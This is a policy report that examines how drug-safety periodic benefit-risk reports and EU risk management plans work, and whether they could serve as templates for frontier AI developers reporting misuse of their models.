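# Periodic drug safety reports and risk management plans as templates for AI misuse reporting

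## How drugs are watched after approval, and why AI misuse is compared with them

Drug companies must give regulators periodic safety reports and risk management plans once a medicine is on sale. The company uses the periodic report to review, at set intervals, what it has learned about the medicine's harms and benefits. The plan lists the important risks and commits the company to ways of studying and reducing them. For some drugs, the United States has a stricter counterpart to the plan, the Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS), which sets binding safety measures beyond the label. All three are part of pharmacovigilance, the monitoring of medicines in use. The European Medicines Agency's *Guidelines on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP)* (2025) adopt the World Health Organization's definition of pharmacovigilance, which covers detecting, assessing, understanding and preventing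 adverse effects and any other problem with a medicine.

Frontier developers, the companies that train and offer the most capable general-purpose AI models, have a similar reporting problem. Some of their users deliberately use a model to cause harm or break the law, for instance to write fraudulent emails or plan a cyberattack. The developers see part of this misuse, and governments and the public see much less. Since 2023, several groups of researchers have looked to drug regulation for a remedy, though mostly to parts of it other than periodic safety reports and risk management plans. This report is about whether those two kinds of document would make good templates for reporting AI misuse.

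### What trials cannot show

A new drug goes through three phases of human trials before approval. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023), phase 1 has fewer than 100 participants, lasts several months and is used to find a safe dose. Phase 2 has up to several hundred patients and lasts up to two years. Phase 3 has up to 3,000 volunteers and lasts one to four years. Trials of this size usually show whether a drug works and what its common side effects are, but they are too small to show rare ones.

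Suppose a drug causes liver failure in one of every 10,000 people who take it. The chance of seeing at least one case in a trial is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, where *p* is that probability and *n* is the number of people in the trial who take the drug. This chance is about 26% for 3,000 people, and reaching 95% would take about 30,000. Once a million patients have taken the drug, about 100 will have had liver failure. Real trials are less likely to detect the risk, because some volunteers receive a placebo and because people also develop liver failure for other reasons, so one case among thousands is weak evidence that the drug caused it.

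Trials can also miss harms because their conditions differ from ordinary use. The doctors who run a trial choose the patients, fix the dose and watch for trouble. They usually leave out pregnant women, and often children, the very old and people with several illnesses, partly to protect them and partly to keep the results easy to interpret. After approval, many of these people take the drug anyway. Some patients double the dose or combine it with other medicines, and doctors prescribe it for conditions in which nobody has tested it. Harms that take a decade to develop also have time to appear. EU law covers use that departs from the approved terms. The European Medicines Agency says one of the law's aims is to prevent harm from medicines used "within or outside the terms of marketing authorisation". Drug regulators count much of this use as misuse, a broader meaning than the word has for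 AI, because a patient can misuse a drug by knowingly taking too many tablets without intending to harm anyone.

### From a single case to a safety concern

The company licensed to sell a medicine, called the authorisation holder, has legal duties to collect and report safety information, separate from the regulator's duties. In the US the regulator is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In the EU the national authorities, the European Commission and the European Medicines Agency share the regulator's role, and the agency coordinates the work.

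Most of what they learn starts with a case report, in which a doctor, pharmacist or patient tells the company or the authority that they suspect a medicine harmed one person. Patients can report for themselves in every EU country under legislation in force since 2012. A valid case needs only an identifiable reporter, an identifiable patient, a suspected medicine and a suspected reaction. The rules deliberately do not require the reporter to show that the medicine was the cause, because a doctor who waited for proof would seldom report anything.

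A signal is information from one or more sources that suggests a new risk, or a change in a known one, and that someone judges worth investigating. One striking case can be enough, but more often analysts search large collections of reports for combinations of drug and reaction that appear more than expected. One common method compares the share of a drug's reports that mention a reaction with the share for all other drugs. If 10 of the 500 reports about a drug mention liver failure (2%), compared with 0.5% of the reports about all other drugs, the ratio is 4, and the pair deserves a closer look. The method works without data on how many people took the drug, but it therefore can't measure how often the reaction happens. To measure that, analysts also need the exposure, an estimate of how many people used the product and how much they used. Publicity about a suspected harm can also raise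 the ratio by prompting more people to report it.

A signal that survives investigation and matters enough becomes a safety concern. There are three kinds of safety concern. Liver failure is an important identified risk if there is good evidence that the drug causes it, and an important potential risk if the link is plausible but unproved. If the trials left out patients with existing liver disease, so that nobody knows how they would fare on the drug, that gap is also a safety concern, called missing information. The company must list the gap and keep it listed until someone has acted on it. This last category has no obvious counterpart in how AI developers write about misuse.

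### Urgent reports and periodic review

Under EU law, the holder of a drug's marketing authorisation must pass on reports of serious suspected reactions to the regulator within 15 days, and reports of non-serious ones within 90 days. The FDA also sets a 15-day limit, for reactions that are both serious and unexpected. Each report covers one patient, and these reports let the regulator act before many people have died from the same problem.

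Companies review a drug's safety periodically because case reports alone do not show whether a harm is becoming more frequent, whether last year's warning had any effect, or whether the drug still does more good than harm. For each review, the company gathers the case reports, trial results, published research and data on how much the drug has been used, up to a cut-off date called the data lock point. It then reassesses the balance of benefit and risk and reports its findings. The European Medicines Agency treats case reporting and periodic review as distinct but connected parts of drug monitoring, with separate guidance modules for adverse reaction reports, signals, periodic reports and risk management.

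A company sends an urgent report only when something has happened, so a year without one may mean that the drug did no harm or that nobody looked. The company must file a periodic report either way, and must explain in it where it looked for harm. The focus here is on periodic review and the risk management plans tied to it. Urgent reports matter mainly as one of the inputs to that review.

### The parallel with AI misuse

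AI developers also test their models before release. They measure dangerous capabilities and employ red teams, who act as attackers and try to make the model misbehave. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, argue that such tests cannot fully predict a model's effects, because risks depend on how people use it and what they connect it to. A model with access to other software tools, for example, may do things its testers never saw. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, add that other companies adapt a model after release by training it further, and can unintentionally weaken its safety features.

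Red-teaming an AI model resembles a drug trial, but only loosely. Patients' biology largely determines how often a rare drug reaction occurs, whereas people who misuse a model search for its weak points, share what they find and change tactics when a safeguard stops them. A good red team imitates that search, so a few hundred testers may find more than a random sample of users would. Because people who misuse models change tactics, the misuse rate in one quarter may be of little use for predicting the next quarter's, which is an argument for measuring it at regular intervals.

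The second half of the parallel is that AI developers, like drug companies, know more about their products than regulators do. Gailmard and colleagues cite Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, who warned publicly in 2023 that advanced AI could add to biological risks. His warning drew on internal studies with experts that the company had not published. Misuse probably makes the imbalance worse. A patient who has a bad reaction has good reason to tell a doctor, but a fraudster will not report himself and his victim may never learn that a model wrote the email, so the developer's logs are often the only good record.

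An AI developer doesn't always hold the data on how its models are used. Stein and colleagues trace who holds this data in different arrangements. OpenAI develops ChatGPT's models, hosts them and runs the application, so it can see usage at every stage. When Duolingo builds a language tutor on an OpenAI model, Duolingo holds the data on its users, and both Duolingo and those users may expect the model's host to respect their privacy. When a developer releases a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), anyone can download them and run the model on their own machine, which makes it very difficult to collect usage data at scale. A reporting duty modelled on the drug authorisation holder's therefore fits closed models much better than open ones.

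### What four works took from drug regulation

*Safe before sale*, written by Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, is the most detailed of the four comparisons. It draws on a literature review and interviews with 20 experts. Its main model is the FDA's regulation of Class III medical devices, the agency's highest risk class, with some features of drug regulation added. Above all, it proposes that developers should need a regulator's approval before wide release. For the period after release, it borrows complaint channels, the disclosure of incidents and near misses, and a counterpart to the product recall, which would require developers to restrict, suspend or retire a model if misuse or other harm came to light. The AI Now Institute's *What can we learn from the FDA model for AI regulation* argues that FDA methods carry over best to finished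 applications and much less well to base models.

Stein and Dunlop describe the FDA as reviewing safety and efficacy data on marketed products every six to 12 months. They favour a proposal that AI companies report to regulators before training a model, periodically during training, and before and after deployment, but they do not develop this into a recurring report, with set contents, on a released model. They mention Risk Minimization Action Plans, the forerunners of the REMS, only in one sentence of the historical background. They also acknowledge that their sample of experts was small and that many of those experts may already have favoured an FDA model.

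A 2024 paper by the same two authors and Jamie Bernardi turns to monitoring after release. They draw on how the FDA links information to action. The agency connects the effects of a drug across the population with what individual doctors observe, and can then add a warning to the label or, in the extreme case, take the drug off the market. Stein and colleagues want governments to ask AI companies for comparable data, including the number of users, the volume of use, and misuse statistics such as declined requests and closed accounts. They warn that a company that must report the misuse it detects has a reason to detect less, and that the details can help attackers. They also suggest regular streams of aggregated data, like those that payment companies supply to Britain's Office for National Statistics. This comes close to periodic reporting and would supply the exposure figures that incident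 reports lack, but companies would not have to explain what the numbers mean for the risk or how they intend to respond.

A third treatment appears in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom's request for policy advice prompted. Bommasani and colleagues adopt adverse event reporting, the medical term for collecting reports of harm after release, and cite the American systems for drugs and vaccines among their precedents. Reporting would be mandatory for developers and voluntary for users, and would start with a tightly defined set of harms so that trivial reports do not bury serious ones. They say costs would be low because a company pays only when an event occurs. But if companies report only when an event occurs, a lack of reports is ambiguous, as described above, and Bommasani and colleagues cite evidence of poor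 compliance with mandatory reporting of vaccine reactions. Elsewhere in the report, they propose that the companies that host models publish periodically on how widely the economy has adopted AI, but they do not mention misuse in that proposal.

Gailmard and colleagues developed the adverse event idea in more detail, comparing 11 existing reporting systems, including the FDA's drug database. Manufacturers must report to that database, and doctors and patients can do so voluntarily. Lindsey Gailmard and Drew Spence also belonged to the writing group for the California work, and their co-author Daniel Ho was a senior adviser on it. Stein and Dunlop worked on the other two works, so the four represent roughly two schools of thought, which disagree about priorities. Stein and Dunlop argued in 2023 that incident reports catch fewer risks than reviews before and after market entry. Gailmard and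 colleagues think regulators have too little knowledge and too few staff to begin with anything as demanding as licensing, and would start by collecting reports of severe events.

They are also the only ones of the four to compare incident reports directly with periodic ones, and they prefer incident reports. Their example of a periodic report is the quarterly filing that American companies make to the Securities and Exchange Commission, in which a company assesses its own risks and has wide discretion over what to say. A report triggered by a real event leaves the company less discretion and gives the regulator the underlying facts. This is a good objection to relying on periodic reports alone. Drug regulators avoid much of the problem because they receive serious cases one by one, well before the periodic report arrives, and can check the company's account against their own database. An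 AI regulator that received periodic reports but no case reports could not make that check.

Case reports have the opposite weakness. Without figures on use, nobody can turn a count of incidents into a rate, a problem Gailmard and colleagues put first among the limits of their own proposal. A hundred reports of a model helping with phishing would be alarming for a service with 10,000 users and hard to interpret for one with 100 million. For medicines, the authorisation holder has to supply figures on use in the periodic report.

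## The periodic benefit-risk evaluation report

The periodic benefit-risk evaluation report (PBRER) is the international format for a drug company's periodic report on an active substance. Regulators and companies from the EU, Japan and the United States agreed on it through what is now the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), so that a company can send one report to authorities around the world. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) adopted the text in December 2012, and EMA's *ICH guideline E2C (R2) on periodic benefit-risk evaluation report (PBRER)* (2013) divides the report into 20 sections. In the EU the report keeps its older name, periodic safety update report (PSUR), and the law requires companies to follow the PBRER structure. EMA's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module VII* (2013) applies the format to the EU and adds a regional appendix.

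A company must complete every section, even if only to state that it has nothing to report, so that an assessor can tell an empty result from an omission.

### Actions, exposure and patterns of use

The report begins with the drug's approval status around the world and the safety actions taken during the reporting interval. The company lists significant actions by anyone with authority over the drug, including itself, regulators and the ethics committees that oversee trials. For example, a regulator may have withdrawn the drug from one country's market, or the company may have stopped a trial early or written to doctors about a new risk. The company also gives the reason for each action, if known. EMA's *Explanatory Note to GVP Module VII* (2026) warns that a phrase such as "interruption of the placing on the market" is too vague, because assessors need to judge whether the reason affects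 the drug's balance of benefit and risk.

The company then lists the changes it has made to its reference safety information, such as a new warning, a newly recognised side effect or a new group of patients who should not take the drug. This information is usually the safety part of a core data sheet, the company's master document on the drug, from which it derives the labels for individual countries. In the rest of the report, the company examines whether the new data agree with the data sheet.

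The company then estimates exposure to the drug, giving one figure for the interval and, where possible, another for the whole period since first approval. EMA prefers a count of patients. A company that cannot produce one may use patient-days or the number of prescriptions, and may use sales, in tonnes or dosage units, only if it has neither. The company breaks the figures down by sex, age, dose, region and the condition treated, and separately covers groups that trials tend to leave out, such as pregnant women and people with liver disease. It must also explain its method and the method's limits. If it changes the method, it shows results from both the old and new methods in that report, so that readers don't mistake the change in method for a change in use.

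Estimates based on sales can be very rough. Suppose a company sells 73 million tablets in half a year and the usual dose is two tablets a day. That is enough for 36.5 million days of treatment, or 100,000 patient-years. The patients could be 200,000 people who took the drug for the whole six months, or a million people who took it for about five weeks each. If the company has received ten reports of liver failure, the reported rate is one per 10,000 patient-years in both cases. But if the danger is greatest in the first week of treatment, the company needs to know how many people started the drug, and that number could vary at least fivefold for the same sales. The true rate may also be well above the reported one, because doctors do not report every case.

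The report covers misuse under the same heading as exposure. The company briefly describes any pattern of use that it has become aware of and considers relevant to interpreting the safety data, with numbers if it has them. The guideline's examples include overdose, abuse, misuse and use beyond the recommendations, such as patients taking an epilepsy drug for migraine. This part of the format does not require the company to look for misuse or estimate how common it is. Later in the report, the company considers whether each risk arose from misuse, but the format treats misuse mainly as an explanation for harm to patients. An AI misuse report based on this format would have to make misuse its main subject.

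### Cases and signals

The company reports cases in two tables. The first counts every serious event in clinical trials among people who took the drug, a comparison drug or a placebo, whether or not anyone suspected the drug of causing it. With many patients, comparing event rates between these groups is more informative than asking what caused each event. The second table counts suspected reactions from ordinary use and shows the count for the interval next to the running total. Both tables sort events by organ system, using a standard dictionary of medical terms, and the company must not add analysis or conclusions at this point.

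The next sections present findings from trials, observational studies, laboratory work and published research. The company also reports patterns of medication error, even when nobody was harmed, and circumstances that could lead to an error, such as two packages that look alike. It also reports evidence that the drug failed to work, since a trial that shows no benefit from a drug meant to prevent heart attacks, for example, may reveal a serious risk to the people who depend on it.

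The signal table is the part of the report that most resembles a case log. The company adds a signal only after screening the information and deciding to evaluate it further, so an unusually high count of reports is not enough by itself. In the guideline's filled-in example, the two signals for an unnamed drug are stroke and Stevens-Johnson syndrome, a rare and sometimes fatal reaction in which the skin blisters and peels.

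| Column | First signal | Second signal |
|---|---|---|
| Signal term | Stroke | Stevens-Johnson syndrome |
| Date detected | Month and year | Month and year |
| Status | Ongoing | Closed |
| Date closed | None yet | Month and year |
| Source | Published meta-analysis of trials | Case reports from doctors and patients, and one case in a trial after approval |
| Reason for evaluation and key data | Significantly more strokes | No cases before approval, then four within six months with no other apparent cause and plausible timing; rash already a known risk |
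| Method of evaluation | Review of the meta-analysis and other data | Follow-up of the reports, including a hospital visit; review by a company dermatologist; literature search |
| Action taken or planned | Pending | New warning; letter to cancer doctors, with a survey of its effect planned six months later; risk management plan updated |

The table shows a regulator how long each signal has been open and what the company has done about it. Open signals stay in the table, so the company cannot drop an awkward one unnoticed between reports. Regulators can also ask a company to watch a topic that is not yet a signal, and the company must then report the result even if it found nothing.

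### Evaluating the risks

The company starts this part with the safety concerns as they stood at the beginning of the interval, which it normally takes from the risk management plan if there is one. It then explains why it refuted each signal it closed or classified it as a potential or identified risk. The explanation covers the data it searched, the search terms, the analysis and the conclusion.

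Outsiders most need this detail for refuted signals, because a company has an interest in finding that its drug is not to blame. EMA tells companies that they cannot reject a case merely because the reporting doctor thought the drug was not responsible. It also describes companies that mentioned deaths in a signal evaluation without explaining them, which led to a series of questions from the assessors. If the evidence neither confirms nor refutes a signal, the company normally takes it up again in its next report. Once the regulators agree that a signal is refuted, the company should not have to do further special monitoring as a precaution.

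The company then describes each important risk using all the data so far. It gives the number of cases and the extent of use, states how precise both figures are, and discusses who is most at risk, how severe the harm is, and whether doctors can prevent or reverse it. It also describes gaps in its knowledge.

Finally, the company reports whether its measures to reduce the risks are working. Since 2025, EU rules have also required the report to include updates on how far the company has implemented the measures and the results of any assessment of their effectiveness that matters for the balance of risk and benefit. The company should use these findings to propose new measures, changes to existing ones, or an end to those that patients no longer need.

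### Why the report covers benefits

The first version of the ICH guideline, from 1996, covered only safety. Companies compared new safety information with exposure to see whether the reference safety information needed to change. The 2012 revision added a formal evaluation of benefit, because regulators had increasingly recognised that they could not judge an important new risk without considering the drug's benefits. Liver failure in one of every 10,000 patients might be acceptable for a drug that greatly prolongs the lives of people with cancer, but unacceptable for a headache remedy when safer painkillers exist. A regulator that knows only the rate has little basis for choosing between adding a warning and withdrawing the drug.

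Benefits also change after approval. Bacteria can become resistant to an antibiotic, or a drug may turn out to work less well in ordinary patients than in trial participants. The company therefore describes the evidence of benefit it had at the start of the interval, then any new evidence. This part can be short when neither the risks nor the benefits have changed much.

The company then weighs the benefits against the risks, separately for each approved use. It describes the medical need and the alternatives, including no treatment, names the benefits and risks that matter most, and explains how uncertainty in the evidence affects its judgement. It must leave out cost-effectiveness. It may use a quantitative method, but the guideline does not prescribe one. When the FDA consulted on the draft, BIO (2012), the American biotechnology industry's trade association, complained that the only advice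 on method was that a company should clearly explain whatever method it had used. BIO also asked how a company could write one worldwide judgement when countries had approved the drug for different uses.

A fixed formula would make reports easier to compare, but one formula probably couldn't work for both a vaccine and a cancer drug. Without a formula, the company has a lot of discretion, and assessors can check its reasoning only if the report explains it clearly.

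In the last main section, the company proposes actions, such as a label change, a new study or a further risk minimisation measure, and considers whether to add them to the risk management plan.

### When a report is due

The timetable starts from the international birth date, the day any country first approved any company's product containing the active substance. Data lock points, the cut-off dates for the data in each report, follow at regular intervals. If all authorities use the same birth date, a company can send them reports with the same cut-off, even if some want a report every six months and others once a year.

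A report covering up to 12 months is due within 70 days of the data lock point, and a report covering a longer period is due within 90 days. If the data lock point is 1 September 2026, a six-month report is due by 10 November. The company puts important findings that arrive during writing in a section for late-breaking information. Regulators can also request an ad hoc report outside the normal cycle, which is due within 90 days unless the request sets a different deadline.

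By default, the EU requires a report every six months for a drug's first two years on the market, every year for the next two, and every three years after that. For many substances, a published list of EU reference dates overrides this schedule and sets each substance's reporting frequency, data lock point and submission date. According to EMA's *Periodic safety update reports (PSURs)*, the list is legally binding and takes precedence even over conditions in a drug's licence. EMA updates the list every month, and changes normally take effect six months later. Makers of generic drugs have to report routinely only if the list or their licence requires it, but an authority can demand a report at other times.

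The reporting frequency depends on risk. *Predicting the submission frequency of periodic safety update reports* (Gordillo-Marañón, Candore and colleagues, 2024) lists the official criteria. Regulators want more frequent reports on drugs that are new and have little safety data, have recently come into wider use, are likely to be taken by vulnerable or poorly studied patients, or have a potential for misuse, overdose or dependency. When EMA created its list of reporting frequencies in 2012, it gave 1,880 of the 3,349 entries a 13-year cycle. Most of these were old products with no safety issue that called for frequent review.

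In the United States, federal regulation 21 CFR 314.80 requires a company to report every quarter for the first three years after US approval and then once a year. The company submits the case reports that it did not have to send within 15 days, analyses them together with the 15-day reports, and describes what it has done in response. It does not have to reassess the drug's benefits. The FDA lets a company submit a PBRER instead if it first obtains a waiver.

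### From the signal table to a new label

Suppose the drug in the guideline's example is sold in several EU countries. By the time the company submits its report, it has closed the signal for Stevens-Johnson syndrome, added a warning to its own reference document and written to cancer doctors. But other companies may sell the same substance without the warning on their labels. EU regulators therefore assess all the reports on a substance together, in a procedure called the single assessment. According to EMA's *Optimising safety information for medicines in Europe throughout product lifecycle*, before 2015 companies often sent reports on the same substance to different national authorities at different times.

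If a substance has at least one EU-wide licence, one member of the Pharmacovigilance Risk Assessment Committee (PRAC), EMA's safety committee, leads the assessment. Most PRAC members come from national authorities. If all the licences are national, one member state leads instead. The assessor has 60 days under the EMA timetable to write a preliminary report. Here, the assessor would review the four cases, the company's evaluation of them and the current EU labels.

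The companies then have until day 90 to answer questions, comment on the proposed wording or argue that no change is necessary. The assessor can revise the report by day 105, and a company that still disagrees strongly can ask to defend its position to the committee in person. EMA shares the same assessment report with all the companies, without removing any company's data.

PRAC adopts its recommendation by day 120. If it recommends leaving the licences as they are, the procedure ends. If it recommends changing, suspending or revoking a licence, a second body must take a position by day 134. When at least one product has an EU-wide licence, that body is EMA's main committee for human medicines, and the European Commission then makes the binding decision, which can take another 67 days. When all the licences are national, a coordination group of national authorities decides, and the Commission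 steps in only if the group is not unanimous.

For Stevens-Johnson syndrome, the likely outcome is a warning. PRAC normally settles on one wording, which every company in the assessment has to use. For products with an EU-wide licence, the Commission's decision changes the label without a new application from the company. Companies whose products were outside the assessment must also consider whether the warning applies to those products.

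PRAC can also restrict or remove an approved use on safety grounds, but it cannot use the procedure to add one. It can recommend suspending or revoking a licence, although EMA notes that a separate procedure, called a referral, may be better when the decision needs wider scientific debate.

The 70 days for writing the report, the 134 days for assessing it and the 67 days for the Commission's decision add up to 271 days, or about nine months, not counting any wait before the assessment begins. If a patient died at the start of a 12-month reporting interval and everyone relied on the periodic report, the binding decision could come about 21 months after the death.

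The report is therefore a poor way to raise an alarm. Under the ICH guideline, companies should not rely on it to detect new safety concerns or to first notify regulators of significant new safety information. They must send urgent information separately, and both they and the regulators monitor for signals continuously. EMA's *Key Figures in 2025* reports that the agency reviewed 1,201 potential signals that year, about 68% of which came from monitoring EudraVigilance, the EU's database of suspected drug reactions.

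Practice has not always matched this division of labour. Before the revision, 64% of the newly recognised drug reactions in one sample first appeared in a periodic report. A company that assembles all its evidence on a drug will sometimes notice something it missed in the individual cases, even if that is not the report's purpose.

### How often the assessments change anything

Assessors concluded that the label had to change after reviewing 26 (37%) of 70 periodic reports on biotechnology medicines, such as antibodies and hormones, that companies submitted in the EU between July 2008 and June 2010. Only five reports led to no follow-up requirement. But the assessors did not conclude that the overall balance of benefit and risk had changed for any drug still on sale. Label changes followed 46% of reports on products with up to ten years on the market and 15% of reports on older ones, which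 supports longer intervals between reports for older drugs.

Much of the follow-up had little visible effect. For 45 of the products, one report can be compared with the next. The first reports led to requests to review or monitor 106 new potential concerns, and only seven of these had resulted in a label change by the next report. Another 55 led to more follow-up. Assessors seldom declared a concern closed, so the list of concerns to watch tended to grow.

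The benefit of the reports is hard to judge from these figures. Some companies would have changed their labels anyway, and there is no comparable group of drugs without periodic reports. Investigating a concern that turns out to be harmless is also worthwhile if nobody could have known in advance that it was harmless. The figures also predate the current format and the single assessment.

Signals that reach PRAC by other routes lead to changes more often. *Characteristics of drugs safety signals that predict safety related product information update* covers the 300 signals PRAC assessed between September 2012 and May 2016. Of the 172 that met the criteria for analysis, 101 (59%) led to new product information. According to EMA, 26 of the 60 signals PRAC assessed in 2025 led to new product information, and 21 were still under review. This does not show that periodic reports are a worse tool,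 because a signal reaches PRAC only after someone has found a specific problem and confirmed that it deserves attention, whereas a periodic report is due whether or not there is a problem. PRAC issued 906 recommendations on periodic reports in 2025, but EMA's annual figures do not show how many of them changed a label.

### Workload and duplication

In the sample from 2008 to 2010, the median report was 396 pages long and the longest was 30,901. Most of those pages listed individual cases, and without the appendices that contained them, the median fell to 69 pages. BIO told the FDA in 2012 that some of its members' reports were approaching 11,000 pages and that authorities kept asking those companies for more, even though the draft guideline called for concise reports.

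The EU no longer requires companies to include case lists routinely, because regulators already have the individual cases in EudraVigilance. EMA now tells assessors to consider whether requesting a list is likely to produce anything useful.

Duplication has been harder to remove. The revised ICH guideline lets companies reuse sections in other documents, including the risk management plan and the yearly safety report on a drug still in trials. BIO doubted that this would save much work, because the new format was largely the same as the old one, which already took a lot of staff time. It added that the same people usually write both the periodic report and the trial report, so a common cut-off date for both could create a bottleneck. It also wanted to keep a short bridging document that let a company combine existing reports for an authority with a different schedule. BIO argued that companies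 would otherwise have to write several full reports on the same data.

Regulators have a workload problem too. The 13-year cycles that EMA assigned in 2012 were all due to end in 2025, and by February 2022, 1,188 substances still had that date. To spread the dates out, Gordillo-Marañón and colleagues asked experts from national authorities how often companies should report on 45 substances, and fitted a statistical model to the answers. They then applied the model to 1,132 of the postponed substances, and it produced a cycle of nine to ten years for 77% of them.

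They then simulated the effect on regulators, who already expected about 868 assessments in a typical year. If regulators did no more than that, some of the postponed substances would still be waiting for review in 2100. With a target of up to 1,000 a year, they could review them all by 2038, and they chose this option.

Potential for misuse is one of the official criteria, but the national experts did not pick the number of abuse and misuse reports as one of the eight most relevant variables, so the model did not include it. Gordillo-Marañón and colleagues also had to leave out exposure, because they had estimates for only a limited number of the substances.

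## The EU risk management plan, and how valproate showed a plan failing

A periodic report covers a past interval, while a risk management plan (RMP) commits the company to future work on the same medicine, including tests of whether its safety measures succeed. Since July 2012, almost every application for a new EU licence has had to include a plan. PRAC, the safety committee that reviews periodic reports, also advises on the plans. According to EMA's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module XVI* (2024), regulators can license a medicine on condition that the company takes certain safety measures, which go into the plan. A medicine can get and keep its licence only while its benefits outweigh its risks, and for some medicines they do so only if the safety measures work.

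### The parts of the plan

EMA's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module V* (2017) sets out a risk management plan in seven parts. Part I, a short product overview, gives the active substance, the conditions the drug treats, the dose and the form.

In Part II, the safety specification, the company sets out its argument about risk. It describes the patients it expects to treat and the illnesses they tend to have anyway, so that heart attacks common at their age, for example, are not later blamed on the drug. It then summarises the animal studies, the number and kinds of people who took the drug in trials, the groups the trials left out, and any experience from countries where the drug is already on sale. It covers illegal misuse under a separate heading, then explains which risks it considers important and why. The specification ends with a list of safety concerns, on which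 the company bases the rest of the plan.

In Part III, the pharmacovigilance plan, the company says how it will learn more about each concern. Routine work, such as collecting case reports and looking for signals, is enough for many of them. For others, the company promises a study and gives dates for the protocol, the interim results and the final report. Part IV covers studies of whether the drug works, but only those that regulators have made a condition of the licence, such as a trial to check whether a cancer drug that shrinks tumours also prolongs life. Many plans have nothing in this part.

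Part V contains the risk minimisation measures and the company's plans for testing them. Part VI is a summary for the public. Part VII holds the annexes, including study protocols, special questionnaires for following up case reports, the main messages of any educational material, and a log of changes to the plan.

The company has to match every safety concern to a way of learning more and a way of reducing the risk. For an invented drug that causes liver failure in one of every 10,000 patients, the match might look like this:

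| Safety concern | Type | How the company will learn more | How it will reduce the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liver failure | Important identified risk | Questionnaire for each reported case; study of hospital records to find out who is most at risk | Blood test before treatment and every month, required on the label; card telling patients which symptoms need urgent care |
| Birth defects, so far seen only in rabbits | Important potential risk | Register of women who become pregnant while taking the drug | Advice on contraception on the label |
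| Use by people who already have liver disease | Missing information | Study of several hundred such patients | Statement on the label that there is no experience with this group |

An assessor can read along a row and ask whether the study would answer the question and whether the measure fits the risk.

### Which risks go on the list

The match is useful only if the list is short enough for people to act on. According to a thesis abstract published by DGRA, a German association for regulatory affairs, EMA revised Module V in 2017 mainly to make plans functional and proportionate to risk. To do this, EMA narrowed the definition of a safety concern.

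EMA's *Comments received from public consultation on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module V* (2017) collects responses to the draft revision, which included a practical test for whether a potential risk is important. A risk is typically not important if it has little effect on patients, or if confirming it would not change how doctors use the drug. If confirmation would lead doctors to lower the dose or monitor some patients more often, the risk belongs on the list. Similarly, a group of patients left out of trials counts as missing information only if there is a scientific reason to expect the drug's risks to be different in that group.

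Concerns can also be removed from the list. A gap can be removed once the company has adequate data, or once nobody can reasonably expect further work to fill it. Under the draft, an identified risk could be removed if the drug had been on the market for a long time and the required precautions had become standard practice. The Association of the European Self-Medication Industry (AESGP), which represents makers of non-prescription medicines, asked how long "a long time" was and pointed out that standard practice differs between EU countries.

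As a result, the plan's list can be shorter than the one in the same drug's periodic report. In the consultation, EMA asked whether to prioritise a focused list or consistency between the two. AESGP preferred the focused list and wanted EMA to use the narrower definition in the periodic report as well. The difference is defensible because the documents have different uses. In the periodic report, a company weighs a drug's benefits against its risks, so it needs to consider every important risk, including those nobody can do more about. The plan is a list of work to do.

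### The heading on illegal misuse

In the safety specification, the company must consider the potential for misuse for illegal purposes. This is the part of the plan closest to AI misuse, because it covers people who use a medicine to break the law or harm someone else. EMA's earlier version of Module V also had separate headings for overdose, medication errors and the transmission of infections. The 2017 revision kept misuse for illegal purposes as a separate module and moved the other topics into the general discussion of risks.

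The company considers whether people might, for example, sell the drug for recreational use, make an illegal drug from it or put it in someone's drink. If so, it proposes countermeasures, such as smaller packs, controlled access or a special prescription. EU law provides for special prescriptions for narcotics and for other medicines with a substantial risk of abuse, addiction or illegal use. A company can also change the product. After criminals used the sedative Rohypnol to drug their victims, its maker, Roche, reformulated the tablets to dissolve slowly and turn a clear drink blue.

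For most medicines, the company can deal with this heading in a sentence or two. The company assesses the potential for misuse, usually before the drug is on sale, and the heading does not require it to count how often people misuse the drug afterwards. It later learns about misuse mostly from case reports and from the short passage on patterns of use in the periodic report. Neither is a good source on crime, because offenders don't report themselves. A frontier AI developer that adopted the plan as a template could use this heading almost unchanged, but would have to add figures on actual misuse.

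### Routine and additional measures

EMA defines a risk minimisation measure as an intervention meant to prevent adverse reactions or to reduce their frequency, severity or impact on the patient. It distinguishes the message from the tool. The message is the key information about the risk and what the doctor or patient should do about it, such as "test the liver every month". The tool is the means of delivering the message and, sometimes, of making sure people follow it.

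The routine tools, which every medicine has, are the product information for doctors, the leaflet in the box, the text and symbols on the packaging, the pack size and the legal status, which determines whether a patient needs a prescription and of what kind. A company can reduce risk a lot with these alone. For instance, if it sells a toxic painkiller only in packs of 16 tablets, someone who wants to take a fatal overdose has to buy several packs.

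Regulators require additional tools when they doubt the routine ones are enough. Some are educational, such as a guide for doctors or patients, a checklist for prescribers, a form for doctor and patient to go through together, a card for the patient to carry, or a diary. Others control how the drug is used, for example by making supply depend on a test result. The American REMS relies much more on such controls. EMA dropped demonstration kits from the list of additional tools in its 2024 revision of Module XVI. It asks companies to test materials with the people who will use them, plan how to distribute them, and keep advertising out of them.

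The national authorities approve the materials country by country, so doctors in two EU countries may receive different versions of the same guide. During the consultation on Module V, AEFI, a Spanish association of pharmacists working in industry, suggested including the distributed versions in the plan's annexes so that people could trace them. AESGP objected that this would add work for little benefit and force companies to update the plan whenever a country changed its version. AEFI's suggestion would have helped anyone investigating a failed measure, because they need to know exactly what doctors received.

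### When the company has to update the plan

Unlike the periodic report, the plan has no data lock points. A company must submit an updated plan when a regulator asks for one or when the company changes how it manages the risks. Such changes usually follow new information that could significantly alter the balance of benefit and risk, or an important milestone such as the final results of a study.

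The 2016 draft of Module V also advised companies to reconsider the list of safety concerns when they renew a drug's licence after five years, and again when they submit the first periodic report after that renewal. That report usually comes eight or nine years after licensing, when regulators begin to assess generic copies. AESGP also wanted companies to reconsider the list when they propose to sell the drug without a prescription.

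Updating the plan only when something changes saves work, but it relies on someone noticing the change. A measure can fail without triggering an update. For example, doctors who ignore a guide don't report this to the company. The plan therefore depends on the periodic report, in which the company must review its measures by a fixed date, and on the studies the company has promised.

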